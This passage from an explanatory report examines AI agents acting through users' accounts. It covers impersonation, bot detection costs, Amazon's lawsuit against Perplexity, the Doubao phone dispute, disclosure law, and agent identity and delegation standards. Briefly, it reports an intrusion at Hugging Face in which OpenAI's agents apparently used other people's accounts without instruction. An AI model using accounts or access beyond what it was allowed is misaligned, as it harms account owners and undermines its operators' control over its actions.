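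There were seven such journalists. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that nearly 100 articles appeared under their names in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write pitches to editors. They also generated social media comments, which attracted little attention, though one of the outlets had almost two million Facebook followers.

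Hoskins is an invented person rather than a copy of a real one, which affects enforcement. There is no real Hoskins to complain, and editors have no genuine profile to compare with the false one. No innocent person gets the blame, either. A rule against impersonation would not cover him, so an outlet or platform would need a rule against false identities in general.

An editor who received one pitch saw a freelance writer with a plausible article. OpenAI could recognise a single campaign because its own records showed work for several of these writers, but it did not identify the people or organisation behind it.

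Invention and copying can overlap. The invented profiles in the 2009 experiment used photographs of real people under made-up names. Someone who finds her face on such a profile has a reasonable complaint, even if the profile doesn't use her name.

### Why software is harder to spot in a user's browser

Platforms have three common ways of telling software from people. They examine the device and its connection, look for behaviour that is unusual for a person, and set CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines.

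Device checks work best when the software runs somewhere unusual, such as a rented server that places thousands of orders. But the fan's assistant runs on her own laptop over her usual connection, so a check that recognises her device will approve the assistant too.

Behaviour is a better clue, because an agent may fill in a form faster or more regularly than any person. In the 2009 experiments, XING detected the researchers' accounts this way and disabled them for making too many requests, but only after each had viewed about 2,000 profiles. But an assistant that buys two tickets makes no more requests than its user would. The two may also share a session, with the user choosing the seats and the assistant filling in the address. If she uses the assistant every day, the site will come to treat its behaviour as normal for her, and may treat her own shopping as suspicious.

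A puzzle test shows at most that a person was there when it appeared. The fan may well be at her desk and able to solve it, even if software chose the tickets before the test or will choose them after. Current AI models can also read many of the images these tests have relied on.

Better detection would solve only part of the problem, because it shows only whether software is acting. The concert site's operators want to know whether the account holder agreed and whether one buyer is getting more than four tickets. A perfect detector would flag both the fan and the reseller for using software, and it would miss a reseller who hired ten people to type instead.

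The site would do better to compare the orders with one another and with the resale listings, which helps whether a person or software placed the orders. But this does little against a single copied profile or stolen account, because there is no group of accounts to compare.

### What mistakes cost honest users

Suppose 100,000 accounts take part in a sale, and resellers control 500 of them. A detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

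resellers' accounts blocked = 500 × 0.9 = 450

honest customers blocked = 99,500 × 0.01 = 995

More than two thirds of the blocked accounts belong to honest customers. Even if the site reviews their cases the next day and apologises, other people will already have the seats.

These mistakes would affect some customers more than others. Someone who can't use a mouse may control the browser by voice, and a blind customer may use a program that reads the page aloud and moves through it. Both work through software and may behave unlike most customers. People who share an office or university internet connection can also look like one busy buyer.

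The site can reduce the harm by letting every order through and holding back only the transfer of suspicious tickets. A customer who has been wrongly flagged then keeps her seat and answers a question later. A bank can't always wait like this, because a stolen payment may be gone within minutes.

Blocked users also need a way to recover their accounts, and impostors can try to use it too. Quick recovery that asks for little proof helps both owners and impostors, as Meta found. Requiring a passport and a week's wait keeps out more impostors, but also some owners who have no passport or who need the account for work that week. A platform that blocks more people by mistake will be under more pressure to make recovery easy.

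### How common it is

Agents that work in their users' own sessions are probably by far the most common case, because many assistants are designed to work that way. Platforms can't easily count them, since few agents identify themselves.

Public evidence on the harmful kinds consists mostly of individual incidents. The count of Instagram takeovers is large and fairly precise, but it covers only one flaw at one company. Segal calls the Binance theft the first large incident in which the question of what hackers can do with a victim's own AI tools "appears in the public record at all". The best measurements here of profile copying between sites come from an experiment with consenting users, long before AI agents existed. Warnings that agents will copy people across many platforms at once are plausible, because agents can do each step, but there seems to be no public count of how often this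 happens.

There is also little evidence of agents deciding on their own to impersonate a particular person. The closest case is the intrusion at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents used other people's accounts, apparently without being told to. But nothing suggests that they tried to convince anyone they were the accounts' owners.

The lack of reports is only weak evidence that copying is rare. If an agent copies a person's account to a site she never visits, and her contacts believe the copy is her, nobody has a reason to report it.

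## When does an agent that uses its user's account count as an impersonator?

A fan who has an AI assistant buy her concert tickets has given it permission to use her account, but the ticket seller may not have. The assistant correctly identifies her as the buyer, but it lets the seller believe that she clicked the buttons herself. Whether that is impersonation depends on whose permission the assistant needs and whether the seller has a right to know that software is using the account. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, have been disputing both questions in court since November 2025.

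### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the store. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it.

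Amazon alleges in its complaint that it set up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to evade it within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon called the evasion a trespass by "code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called the legal threats bullying. It argued in court that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users" of its browser (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

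Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US hacking law, and on a similar California statute. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Search Engine Land). In her view, the user's consent could not replace Amazon's. Eight days later, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

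At the hearing in June, the appeals judges asked who was entering Amazon's computers. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in, according to Stockopedia. If that analogy were right, Amazon would have had a good case.

The court instead treated the Assistant as a tool, and lifted the injunction on 4 August. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court read "whoever" to mean a person, so it found that the user had accessed Amazon. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, notes that the judges drew on a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others, which explained that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court held that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions does not by itself amount to entry.

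That distinguished the case from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the same court had found a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that those messages did not first pass through a user's machine. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Part of the alleged harm was that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, which is a risk to the shopper more than to Amazon.

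The court assessed only whether Amazon was likely to win, and wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". A court could still reach a different result for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose developer's servers contact the website directly. The ruling also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

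Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon can prove that the servers did more than the judges believed, that could undermine the main factual basis of the August ruling. But the new complaint relies on contract law, so Amazon may not need to win the hacking argument.

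### The case for a right to delegate

People have long let others act for them. The fan could ask her brother to buy the tickets, and few people would call him an impersonator if he used her account with her consent. If she is allowed to do something in her account, it seems odd to forbid her from choosing the tool she does it with.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) makes an economic argument about this question. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let software use privileges she already has. She can withdraw that authority at any time. The software acts as her representative, not as a new owner, and can do only what she could do herself. The right concerns only how she uses the account, so it gives the agent's developer no claim of its own against the platform.

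Their main worry is hold-up, where a platform waits until others have spent money on an agent and then threatens to block it. They model a user, an agent's developer and a platform that share the value the agent creates. Each gets its Shapley value, the average value it adds across every order in which the three could join.

Suppose an agent creates $9 million of value in one shop, and adapting it to that shop costs the developer $3.5 million. If the shop has a veto, nobody gains unless the users, the developer and the shop all agree, so each receives $3 million. The developer would lose $500,000 and so wouldn't build the agent. If the users and the developer could obtain $6 million of the value without the shop's consent, the developer's share would rise to $4 million, making the agent worth building, and the shop's share would fall to $1 million.

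The same model shows why an unlimited right would be a mistake. A security measure that costs $1 million and prevents $3 million of harm is worthwhile overall, but a developer that would bear only $500,000 of that harm has no financial reason to pay for it. Zhang and Xu therefore prefer certified delegation, under which a platform could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent met verifiable standards on matters such as authorisation, record-keeping and data use. Platforms could still block agents that did not meet the standards. Zhang and Xu support this with illustrative simulations, which they do not present as estimates of any real dispute.

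Perplexity might not qualify for this right. Zhang and Xu exclude agents that override access controls, and Amazon says the August update did that. Perplexity could reply that the barrier blocked the Assistant only because it was automated. Without a certification scheme, each side decides for itself whether a barrier is a security measure or a way of shutting out a competitor.

### The platform's case

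A shop also has a strong claim to decide how it sells. Amazon's spokesperson, quoted by Constantin, compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon's customers accepted its conditions of use when they opened their accounts, and these conditions require agents to identify themselves, according to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*.

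The security argument applies even if no agent is malicious. Unusual behaviour becomes a weaker sign of a stolen account when thousands of owners let software act for them. If an agent stores passwords insecurely or orders the wrong size 10,000 times, the shop has to handle the complaints and refunds, even though it didn't choose the agent and can't fix it. Agents may also see other people's information, because a user who lets an agent read her messages also shares what her friends wrote to her, perhaps without their consent.

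Amazon made several of these objections on 20 September, when it blocked Muse, Meta's new personal assistant. It said that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, seemed to capture and store customers' credentials, and bypassed the personalisation in Amazon's shopping pages. Meta had already said that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because it keeps them in secure storage that the agent can use but not read. This answers the charge that the agent sees passwords, but Amazon can still object that another company holds them.

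Amazon has a commercial interest too. Perplexity accuses it of wanting shoppers to see advertisements and sponsored results, which an agent can skip. This interest is legitimate, since advertising helps pay for a shop's website as it does for a newspaper's. News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

But Amazon also makes shopping agents. According to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*, it has tested "Buy For Me", which buys from other companies' websites, and its chief executive said in October 2025 that it was talking to possible agent partners. A company that sells its own agents and decides which others may use its site has an obvious reason to call a competitor unsafe. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block Google's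 and OpenAI's agents too.

Amazon wants agents to identify themselves but also wants to be free to block them, which makes the two sides' demands harder to reconcile. An agent has little reason to identify itself if it is likely to be blocked as a result. Platforms would probably get more honest declarations if they did not usually block the agents that make them.

### The Doubao phone

A similar dispute began in China a month after Amazon sued. On 1 December 2025, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao assistant built into a phone made by ZTE. The assistant could read the screen and tap through other firms' apps on the user's behalf, for example to compare prices in several shops or send a message in WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payments app.

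Within days, users reported that WeChat had logged them out or refused to let them in, and some shopping and banking apps also interrupted the assistant. ByteDance maintained that the assistant acted only with its user's authorisation, but it withdrew the WeChat functions, then restricted the assistant in financial apps, some games and schemes that reward users for activity. These changes gave the platforms most of what they wanted in less than a week, without a court ruling.

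An earlier Chinese judgment suggests that they might also have won in court. In 2016, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court decided a case between Weibo, a social network, and Maimai, a networking app that had taken Weibo users' data through an interface for developers. The court held that such an app needs the platform's permission as well as the users'. Its reasoning is close to Judge Chesney's, but the case was about collecting data, and a court might treat an assistant that only taps buttons differently.

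The platforms' security argument is stronger here than in Amazon's case. An assistant built into the phone can see every app its user opens, so it can see her bank account and her friends' messages. Zhang and Xu's own model favours platform control where social network privacy and identity protection matter most.

### Which rules require disclosure

Four kinds of rule could apply to an agent that uses its user's account, and most of them do not require the agent to tell the platform anything.

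| Rule | What it covers | Must the agent disclose itself to the platform? | To people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US computer-access law | Entering a computer without authorisation | No | No |
| Platform terms | Whatever the contract covers | Yes, if the terms require it, as Amazon's do | Only if the terms require it |
| FTC impersonation rule | Falsely posing as a business or a government body | No | No, but it may not pose as one |
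| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | AI that interacts directly with people, and some AI-generated content | No | Yes, unless it is obvious |

Contract terms are the most direct way to require disclosure, but they bind only those who agreed to them. The fan accepted the concert site's terms, but her assistant's developer may not have. Ropes & Gray cites LinkedIn's dispute with the data company hiQ. LinkedIn failed to stop hiQ with hacking law, but a court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. Amazon would have to show that Perplexity is bound by Amazon's terms, or use another claim, such as unfair competition. It could also close its own customers' accounts, though few shops would want to do that.

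Since April 2024, the FTC's impersonation rule has forbidden anyone to falsely pose as a business or a government body, or as someone who works for one, where this matters to the person deceived. The FTC proposed in 2024 to extend the rule to posing as private individuals. Even then, the rule would hardly apply to the fan's assistant, because the assistant does not falsely pose as her when it makes a purchase she ordered.

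Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. This duty does not apply when an agent fills in a form on a website, because a website is not a person. It probably does apply if the agent then argues about a refund with a member of staff in a chat window. The article also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text and images, but this requirement does not cover actions such as clicking "buy". Commission guidelines can explain how to apply these duties, but they can't create a new duty towards websites.

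### Three ways to buy the same tickets

Suppose first that the fan's assistant buys two seats and identifies itself as software working for her. It deceives nobody, so it is not an impersonator, although the site may still block it if the site's terms exclude agents.

In the second case, which resembles Comet, the assistant buys the same seats without identifying itself. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the fan accessed the site herself, at least if the assistant works through her own browser. If the site's terms require agents to identify themselves, she has probably broken her contract. The assistant is better described as an "undeclared agent" than an "impersonator", because it concealed how the purchase was made but not who the buyer was.

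In the third case, a thief uses her password and has an agent buy the seats with her saved card. He deceives the site's operator about who is buying, which is impersonation in the ordinary sense. He intentionally entered an account without permission, so hacking and fraud law apply to him whether he used an agent or typed the order himself. The FTC's rule, as adopted in 2024, would not cover him because he posed as a private individual. The rule could cover him if he took over a finance director's account and used it to deceive a supplier.

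### What the site would have to know

To tell these cases apart, a monitor at the concert site would have to know whether software placed the order, whether the fan had agreed to this purchase, and whether she had withdrawn her permission beforehand. It is not enough for the agent to declare itself, because a thief's agent could do so truthfully and still have no right to use the account.

The second and third purchases may look identical. Both are made through the fan's account with her saved card, and also from her usual device if the thief controls her laptop. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, advises treating a valid session as evidence of control over the account, not as proof that a human acted. Amazon evidently recognised at least some of Muse's visits, since it showed those users a warning, but it could not tell from this what each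 user had asked for.

For important actions, Loosemore recommends asking the user for fresh confirmation. The site could message the fan the seats and the price and wait for her reply, without finding out whether software had chosen the seats. This would stop the thief unless he could also read her messages. It would be less reliable on a phone like the Doubao phone, where an assistant that can operate every app might answer the message itself.

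Confirmation would also catch much of what the ticket reseller does, because most of his ten customers never asked for tickets to this show. But he could pay them to say yes. His agent would then have every account holder's permission and would not be impersonating anyone, yet one buyer would still get far more than four tickets.

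## Would a verifiable identity for every agent solve these problems?

If every agent carried proof of who ran it and what its user had allowed, the concert site could detect that ten accounts were ordering through one reseller's software. It could then sell the reseller four tickets and refuse the rest. Engineers and lawyers have proposed several ways to provide this proof, mostly by extending familiar tools such as website signatures, app permissions and company registers. These methods work well for agents whose operators are willing to be identified.

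### Identifiers and signatures

An inspector can use an aircraft's tail number to look up its maintenance history. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose a similar ID for each running instance of an AI system. The ID would consist of a unique string and a set of attributes, such as the system's documentation, past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created it or that it created. An investigator could use the linked IDs to trace a sub-agent back to the agent that created it.

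An ID that is only a string of characters proves nothing, because anyone can copy it. Somebody could alter an ID on its way to the site, forge one in a reputable company's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted web connections already prevent tampering in transit. Digital signatures prevent forgery, because the company signs the ID with its private key and the site checks the signature with the matching public key. To stop somebody from reusing a genuine ID, the company has to bind it to what the agent sends, for example by signing both together.

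The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called Web Bot Auth that is developing cryptographic authentication for automated programs that visit websites (Flanagan, 2026, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*). The concert site could learn from a signed request whose software is visiting, but not which customer sent it or what she allowed.

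### One purchase, step by step

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a credential designed to supply that information. The credential extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, two protocols that let people log in to one service through another, or give an app access to an account without sharing a password.

Suppose the fan wants two tickets for Friday's show and will pay up to $400. She registers her assistant with the identity service she uses to log in to websites, and signs a permission. The assistant then sends the concert site three tokens and a signed order. The tokens come from South and colleagues' design, and the signature is the kind that Web Bot Auth is working on.

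| What the assistant sends | Who signs or issues it | What the site can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| The fan's identity token | The identity service | Which customer the order is for |
| The agent's identity token | The identity service, once she has registered the assistant | Which software is ordering, and which instance |
| The delegation token | The fan | That she allowed two tickets for Friday, up to $400, until midnight, and where to check whether she has cancelled |
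| The order | The company that runs the assistant | That the order came from its software and nobody changed it on the way |

The delegation token contains a reference to both identity tokens, so a thief cannot simply attach it to another agent.

Loosemore calls the site's checks Know Your Agent, after the Know Your Customer checks that banks make. The site verifies the signature to find out who sent the order. It then checks that the fan has not cancelled her permission and that it covers this exact purchase. Finally, it applies its own rules, such as the four-ticket limit, and asks her to confirm anything unusual or irreversible. If every check passes, it sells the tickets and sends her a receipt. Otherwise it refuses and gives a reason.

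Suppose the seats cost $360 and the assistant adds a $40 insurance policy. A permission with only a $400 spending limit would allow the policy, while one limited to two tickets would not. South and colleagues therefore want precise rules that ordinary software can enforce. An AI model could translate the fan's instructions into such rules, but she would have to check them before signing, and she may well do so no more carefully than people read other permission requests.

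The site stores the order, the tokens, the time and the result of each check. If the fan later denies that she agreed to buy the tickets, the site can show the permission she signed, which is much better evidence than a ticked box. The same record protects her if the site sold her assistant something she had not allowed.

### Cancelling permission and passing it on

A signature remains valid after the fan changes her mind, so the site must check with the identity service whether she has cancelled, or the permission must expire quickly. If the site checked only once an hour, an agent as fast as the reseller's could place 300 orders before the next check. Checking before every order prevents this, but it shows the identity service where and when she shops.

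The assistant may also pass the purchase to a sub-agent. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, bars an agent from passing on more permission than it has and requires the site to check every delegation back to the fan. Her assistant might restrict the sub-agent to this one site for ten minutes.

This rule has a loophole. The assistant could give two sub-agents the same permission, each for two tickets and $400. Neither would have more than the fan allowed, but together they could spend $800 on four tickets. If they shopped at different sites, neither site would detect this. Somebody has to keep a running total. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one system that tracks an agent's history and budget during a session. A payment card with a $400 limit would also work.

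The survey also covers shared agents. If the fan and her sister use the same sub-agent, the fan's cancellation should not cut off her sister. In one design, a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent permission is valid.

Most of this has been proposed but not deployed. In April 2026, *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several delegations. OAuth handled a single delegation well, which covers the fan's assistant but not its sub-agents.

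### Public registries

With a public registry, anyone who had an agent's identifier could look up who operated it. *AICID* (2026) proposes one for AI systems that write scientific papers. Each entry would list the model and version, the human operator and the date of creation. The operator would have to log in with an ORCID, the identifier that human researchers use, so that software could not register itself. Journals could then automatically flag papers written by AI systems.

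A registry entry can become inaccurate after the operator makes it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) points out that an operator could register an agent, build up a good reputation and then secretly replace the model. This makes little difference to a regulator that wants to fine the operator, who is still responsible, but it matters more to a hospital that gave the agent access because the old model had passed a safety test. The paper proposes detecting the replacement by comparing the agent's behaviour with that of the registered model, but this may be difficult because the same model can behave differently from one run to the next.

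### Companies run by AI

Some lawyers want registration to have legal effects. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", a company with human owners and AI managers. It could hold money, sign contracts and be sued. A legal act would count as the company's only if it carried a digital certificate identifying the company. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could grant limited permissions to other agents.

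If the reseller had to trade through such a company, every ticket purchase would be traceable to him, which provides thin identity, the link from an act to a human. Arbel and colleagues rely on incentives for thick identity, which separates one agent from another. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, and the company would own both. So its managers would have good reason to share control only with agents that share their goals, and companies that chose badly would eventually run out of money. A court could fine the company without working out which of its agents had acted.

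The main weakness is that agents need the certificate only for acts that depend on legal recognition, such as buying tickets or taking out a loan. They don't need one to copy somebody's profile or to break into computers, as agents did at Hugging Face. Algorithmic corporations could therefore make ordinary business easier to trace, but the worst acts would remain about as hard to trace as before unless investigators could follow the payments for computing power.

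Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough people to adopt the scheme voluntarily and discuss making it mandatory. They also consider the objection that AI-run companies could accumulate wealth and gradually take power away from people.

### Registered agents with the law attached

Blycha and colleagues propose registering agents as legal objects, which the law would treat more like ships than companies. Each agent would be tied to at least one identified person or organisation. Lawyers and programmers would turn the relevant contracts and laws into instructions that software evaluates whenever the agent acts. Whoever had authority over the agent could also revoke its permission to act, which Blycha and colleagues call a legal kill switch.

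Under this scheme, the reseller's agent would be registered in the reseller's name, and software would check its orders against the four-ticket limit before they went through. But for rules that need judgement, the software would make the same errors as automated monitors do.

Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. Probably the most serious limit they list is that participants may operate outside the framework. The agents most likely to break the rules would have the least reason to register, and a site that admitted only registered agents and people would still let in an unregistered agent working in a customer's browser.

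### Where the standards stand

Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying agents was a recurring theme at IETF 127, held in San Francisco in November 2026. The group responsible for OAuth met with WIMSE, a group that works on identities for running software. They discussed whether an identifier refers to a program or to one running copy of it, a distinction that existing standards have not always made clear.

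Another session, AUDIT, dealt with tracing what agents do on other people's behalf. Kühlewind (2026) had requested such a session in May, in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. The IETF declined that request in July, so the subject appears to have gained support since. A related IETF draft, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), is meant to let investigators reconstruct the whole chain from a user's intention to the final act.

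Many proposals exist. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, found two unrelated proposals, both called AAuth. One would extend OAuth, and the other has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect. A third proposal, AIMS, describes how existing standards could work together. Otsuka and colleagues noted in April that its security sections were unfinished. AIMS has since become part of WIMSE's work.

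*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), a draft with co-authors at Anthropic and OpenAI, would let an agent use another company's service without an administrator setting up access for each agent. It does not cover agents that act for a user, such as the fan's assistant, and it has no formal standing at the IETF.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February, it asked basic questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or change with each task. The paper received more than 600 responses. In a November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) described a demonstration project that was still only planned.

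NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August, explains why progress is uneven. A company can manage its own agents with existing protocols because it controls both the agents and the systems they use. The concert site has little control over its customers' agents and may not recognise them. The FIDO Alliance, known for its passwordless login standards, is looking at ways to tie an agent's credentials to its user's identity, but NIST says this work is still in its early phases.

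### How many agents identify themselves

Arkose Labs found that 97.7% of the agent sessions it considered legitimate carried no verified disclosure. This is a vendor's own data, but it gives some idea of how far adoption has to go. Stojan adds that Arkose classified 77.4% of all AI agent sessions as legitimate. Out of 1,000 sessions, 774 would be legitimate, and 756 of those would be undeclared. A site that blocked every undeclared agent would turn away those 756 legitimate sessions to stop at most 226 others.

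Companies often fail to identify even their own agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. Stojan reports, based on vendor-sponsored surveys, that 68% of organisations cannot reliably tell agents from people in their logs. These companies could make considerable progress without waiting for a new standard.

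Chan and colleagues compare agent IDs with HTTPS, the encrypted connections that most websites now use. HTTPS became normal without central enforcement, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked it. Sites could similarly encourage agent IDs, for example by letting identified agents skip CAPTCHAs. But a website loses almost nothing by adopting HTTPS, whereas Amazon may block an agent that identifies itself. Chan and colleagues recommend that sites continue to admit agents without IDs, perhaps with stricter request limits.

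### What identity would change

A verifiable identity makes attribution much easier for agents that declare themselves. The concert site could trace an order directly to the reseller, instead of working through an address, an account, a login and an instance. In the consumer-lending case, the shared service accounts could not show which agent did what, but separate credentials would have.

IDs help less when investigators already have another way to trace an agent. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that creates sub-agents to make scam phone calls. With IDs, the police could trace the calls back to the original agent and its user. But the police could also trace the sub-agents' internet addresses, so Chan and colleagues conclude, conservatively, that IDs might only save the police time.

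A verifiable identity does little to solve the problem of speed, because the reviewer still needs ten minutes to decide whether the order broke a rule, even if software can check the agent's signature in a fraction of a second. Verifiable identities do make rate caps more effective, because a site can apply them to each principal instead of each account. The reseller would then get one allowance rather than ten. Several sites could also report the same misbehaving agent to its operator, who could shut it down everywhere at once.

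A verified identity also does not reveal a breach made up of steps that are each lawful. The importer's agent could sign all three $9,000 payments with valid credentials, and the bank would still not know why the agent had split the money. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares the problem to answering the door: the site knows who is knocking but not whether to let them in.

Stolen accounts are a harder problem. If the thief who has the fan's password can also use it to log in to her identity service, he could register his own agent and sign a permission in her name, and all the signatures would be valid. The site would then have stronger evidence against her than a login alone. Chan and colleagues warn that too much faith in IDs could lead to false accusations against people who lack the expertise to challenge them. The identity service could reduce this risk by requiring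 something besides a password for each new permission, such as a key stored on her phone.

Protecting the tokens helps too. NIST points out that many agents carry credentials that work for anyone who obtains them. Newer protocols make the agent prove that it holds a secret key, so a copied token is useless by itself. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens. None of this would have been enough at Binance, where the attackers used an internal AI tool that already had legitimate access.

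People can also lend their identities, as the reseller's customers might for a fee. Chan and colleagues compare this to an adult buying alcohol for a minor, where the shop checks a genuine ID but the minor still gets the alcohol.

### Limits on the act itself

A site can protect its customers without knowing who or what placed an order. Loosemore recommends spending caps, fresh confirmation, receipts and a way to undo the result, particularly for agents that do not declare themselves.

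If the thief orders tickets through the fan's account, a $400 cap on her card limits what he can spend. If he gets past the request for confirmation, she learns of the purchase from the receipt and can have the site cancel the tickets before he uses them.

These measures can also be fairer than trying to detect software. In the earlier example of a sale with 100,000 accounts, the detector wrongly blocked 995 honest customers. Asking everybody to confirm would take each customer a few seconds, and the site would block only those who did not reply.

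But the site has to ask for confirmation sparingly to avoid approval fatigue, which NIST also warns about. Receipts help only if somebody reads them, and even then some acts cannot be undone. A cap on single payments can backfire by giving an agent like the importer's another reason to split them.

Loosemore is also unsure how far the approach extends beyond payments, which most of the early schemes cover. A spending cap makes sense when an agent buys concert tickets, but an appeal over a housing decision has no price to cap, and the person appealing may not know for months whether the agent made a mistake.

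### What identification reveals about users

An identified agent can reveal more about its user than her browsing history does. Flanagan contrasts a person who visits several airlines' websites with one who tells an agent to find her a cheap flight to a job interview, accommodate her medical condition, and keep her employer from finding out. If the agent passed on the whole instruction as proof of its authority, the airline would learn about her health and her plans to change jobs, although it needed only the dates and the price limit.

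The greater danger is that companies combine such records. If the fan's assistant used the same identifier everywhere, a ticket site, a pharmacy and a landlord could work out that they had the same customer. Chan and colleagues fear that companies would use this information to rank people and unfairly refuse service to some of them, and that governments could force operators to reveal who was behind an agent.

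Many checks do not require a name. South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials, which let a person prove one fact without disclosing others. The concert site needs to know that the fan has not already bought four tickets, and it could check this with a code unique to her. If she had a different code for each site, the companies could not use the codes to match their records.

That code must belong to one real person, or a reseller could create more codes. Proof of personhood shows that somebody is a unique human being without revealing who they are. South and colleagues would combine it with delegation, so that an agent could enter spaces reserved for people if a verified person had sent it. The San Diego broker, who allegedly used about 1,300 accounts, would have needed about 1,300 real people. That would have been expensive, though not impossible, and the invented reseller already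 has the ten he would need. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as proof, and people without a passport or a suitable phone might be shut out.

### Who would run the registry

Whoever runs a registry that every site relies on can decide which agents do business. A government could use it to exclude critics. A company like Amazon, which has its own shopping agents, would have a conflict of interest in running it. The EU already requires a digital identity wallet, but Otsuka and colleagues note that it is designed for citizens, not agents.

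Ramil and colleagues propose giving each agent an identifier based on its own cryptographic key, and using a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, as the registry instead of a central registrar. They argue that a central office could not keep up with agents that copy themselves and disappear within minutes. A blockchain registry would prevent one company or government from controlling access, but anyone could create as many identifiers as they liked. A regulator would still need somebody trustworthy to confirm which person was behind each one.

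The registry could be central without being public. It might give the concert site a code and confirm that the code belongs to a real operator, but release the operator's name only to a regulator or court with a good reason to ask. US securities regulators get customers' names from brokers in a similar way.

Mistakes would also do more harm. If one airline wrongly blocks a travel firm's booking agent now, the firm can still use the others. If the registry removed the agent by mistake, the firm would lose access to every airline that relied on the registry, possibly within seconds. The firm would need a quick appeal to somebody other than the registrar, and a way to keep booking flights in the meantime.
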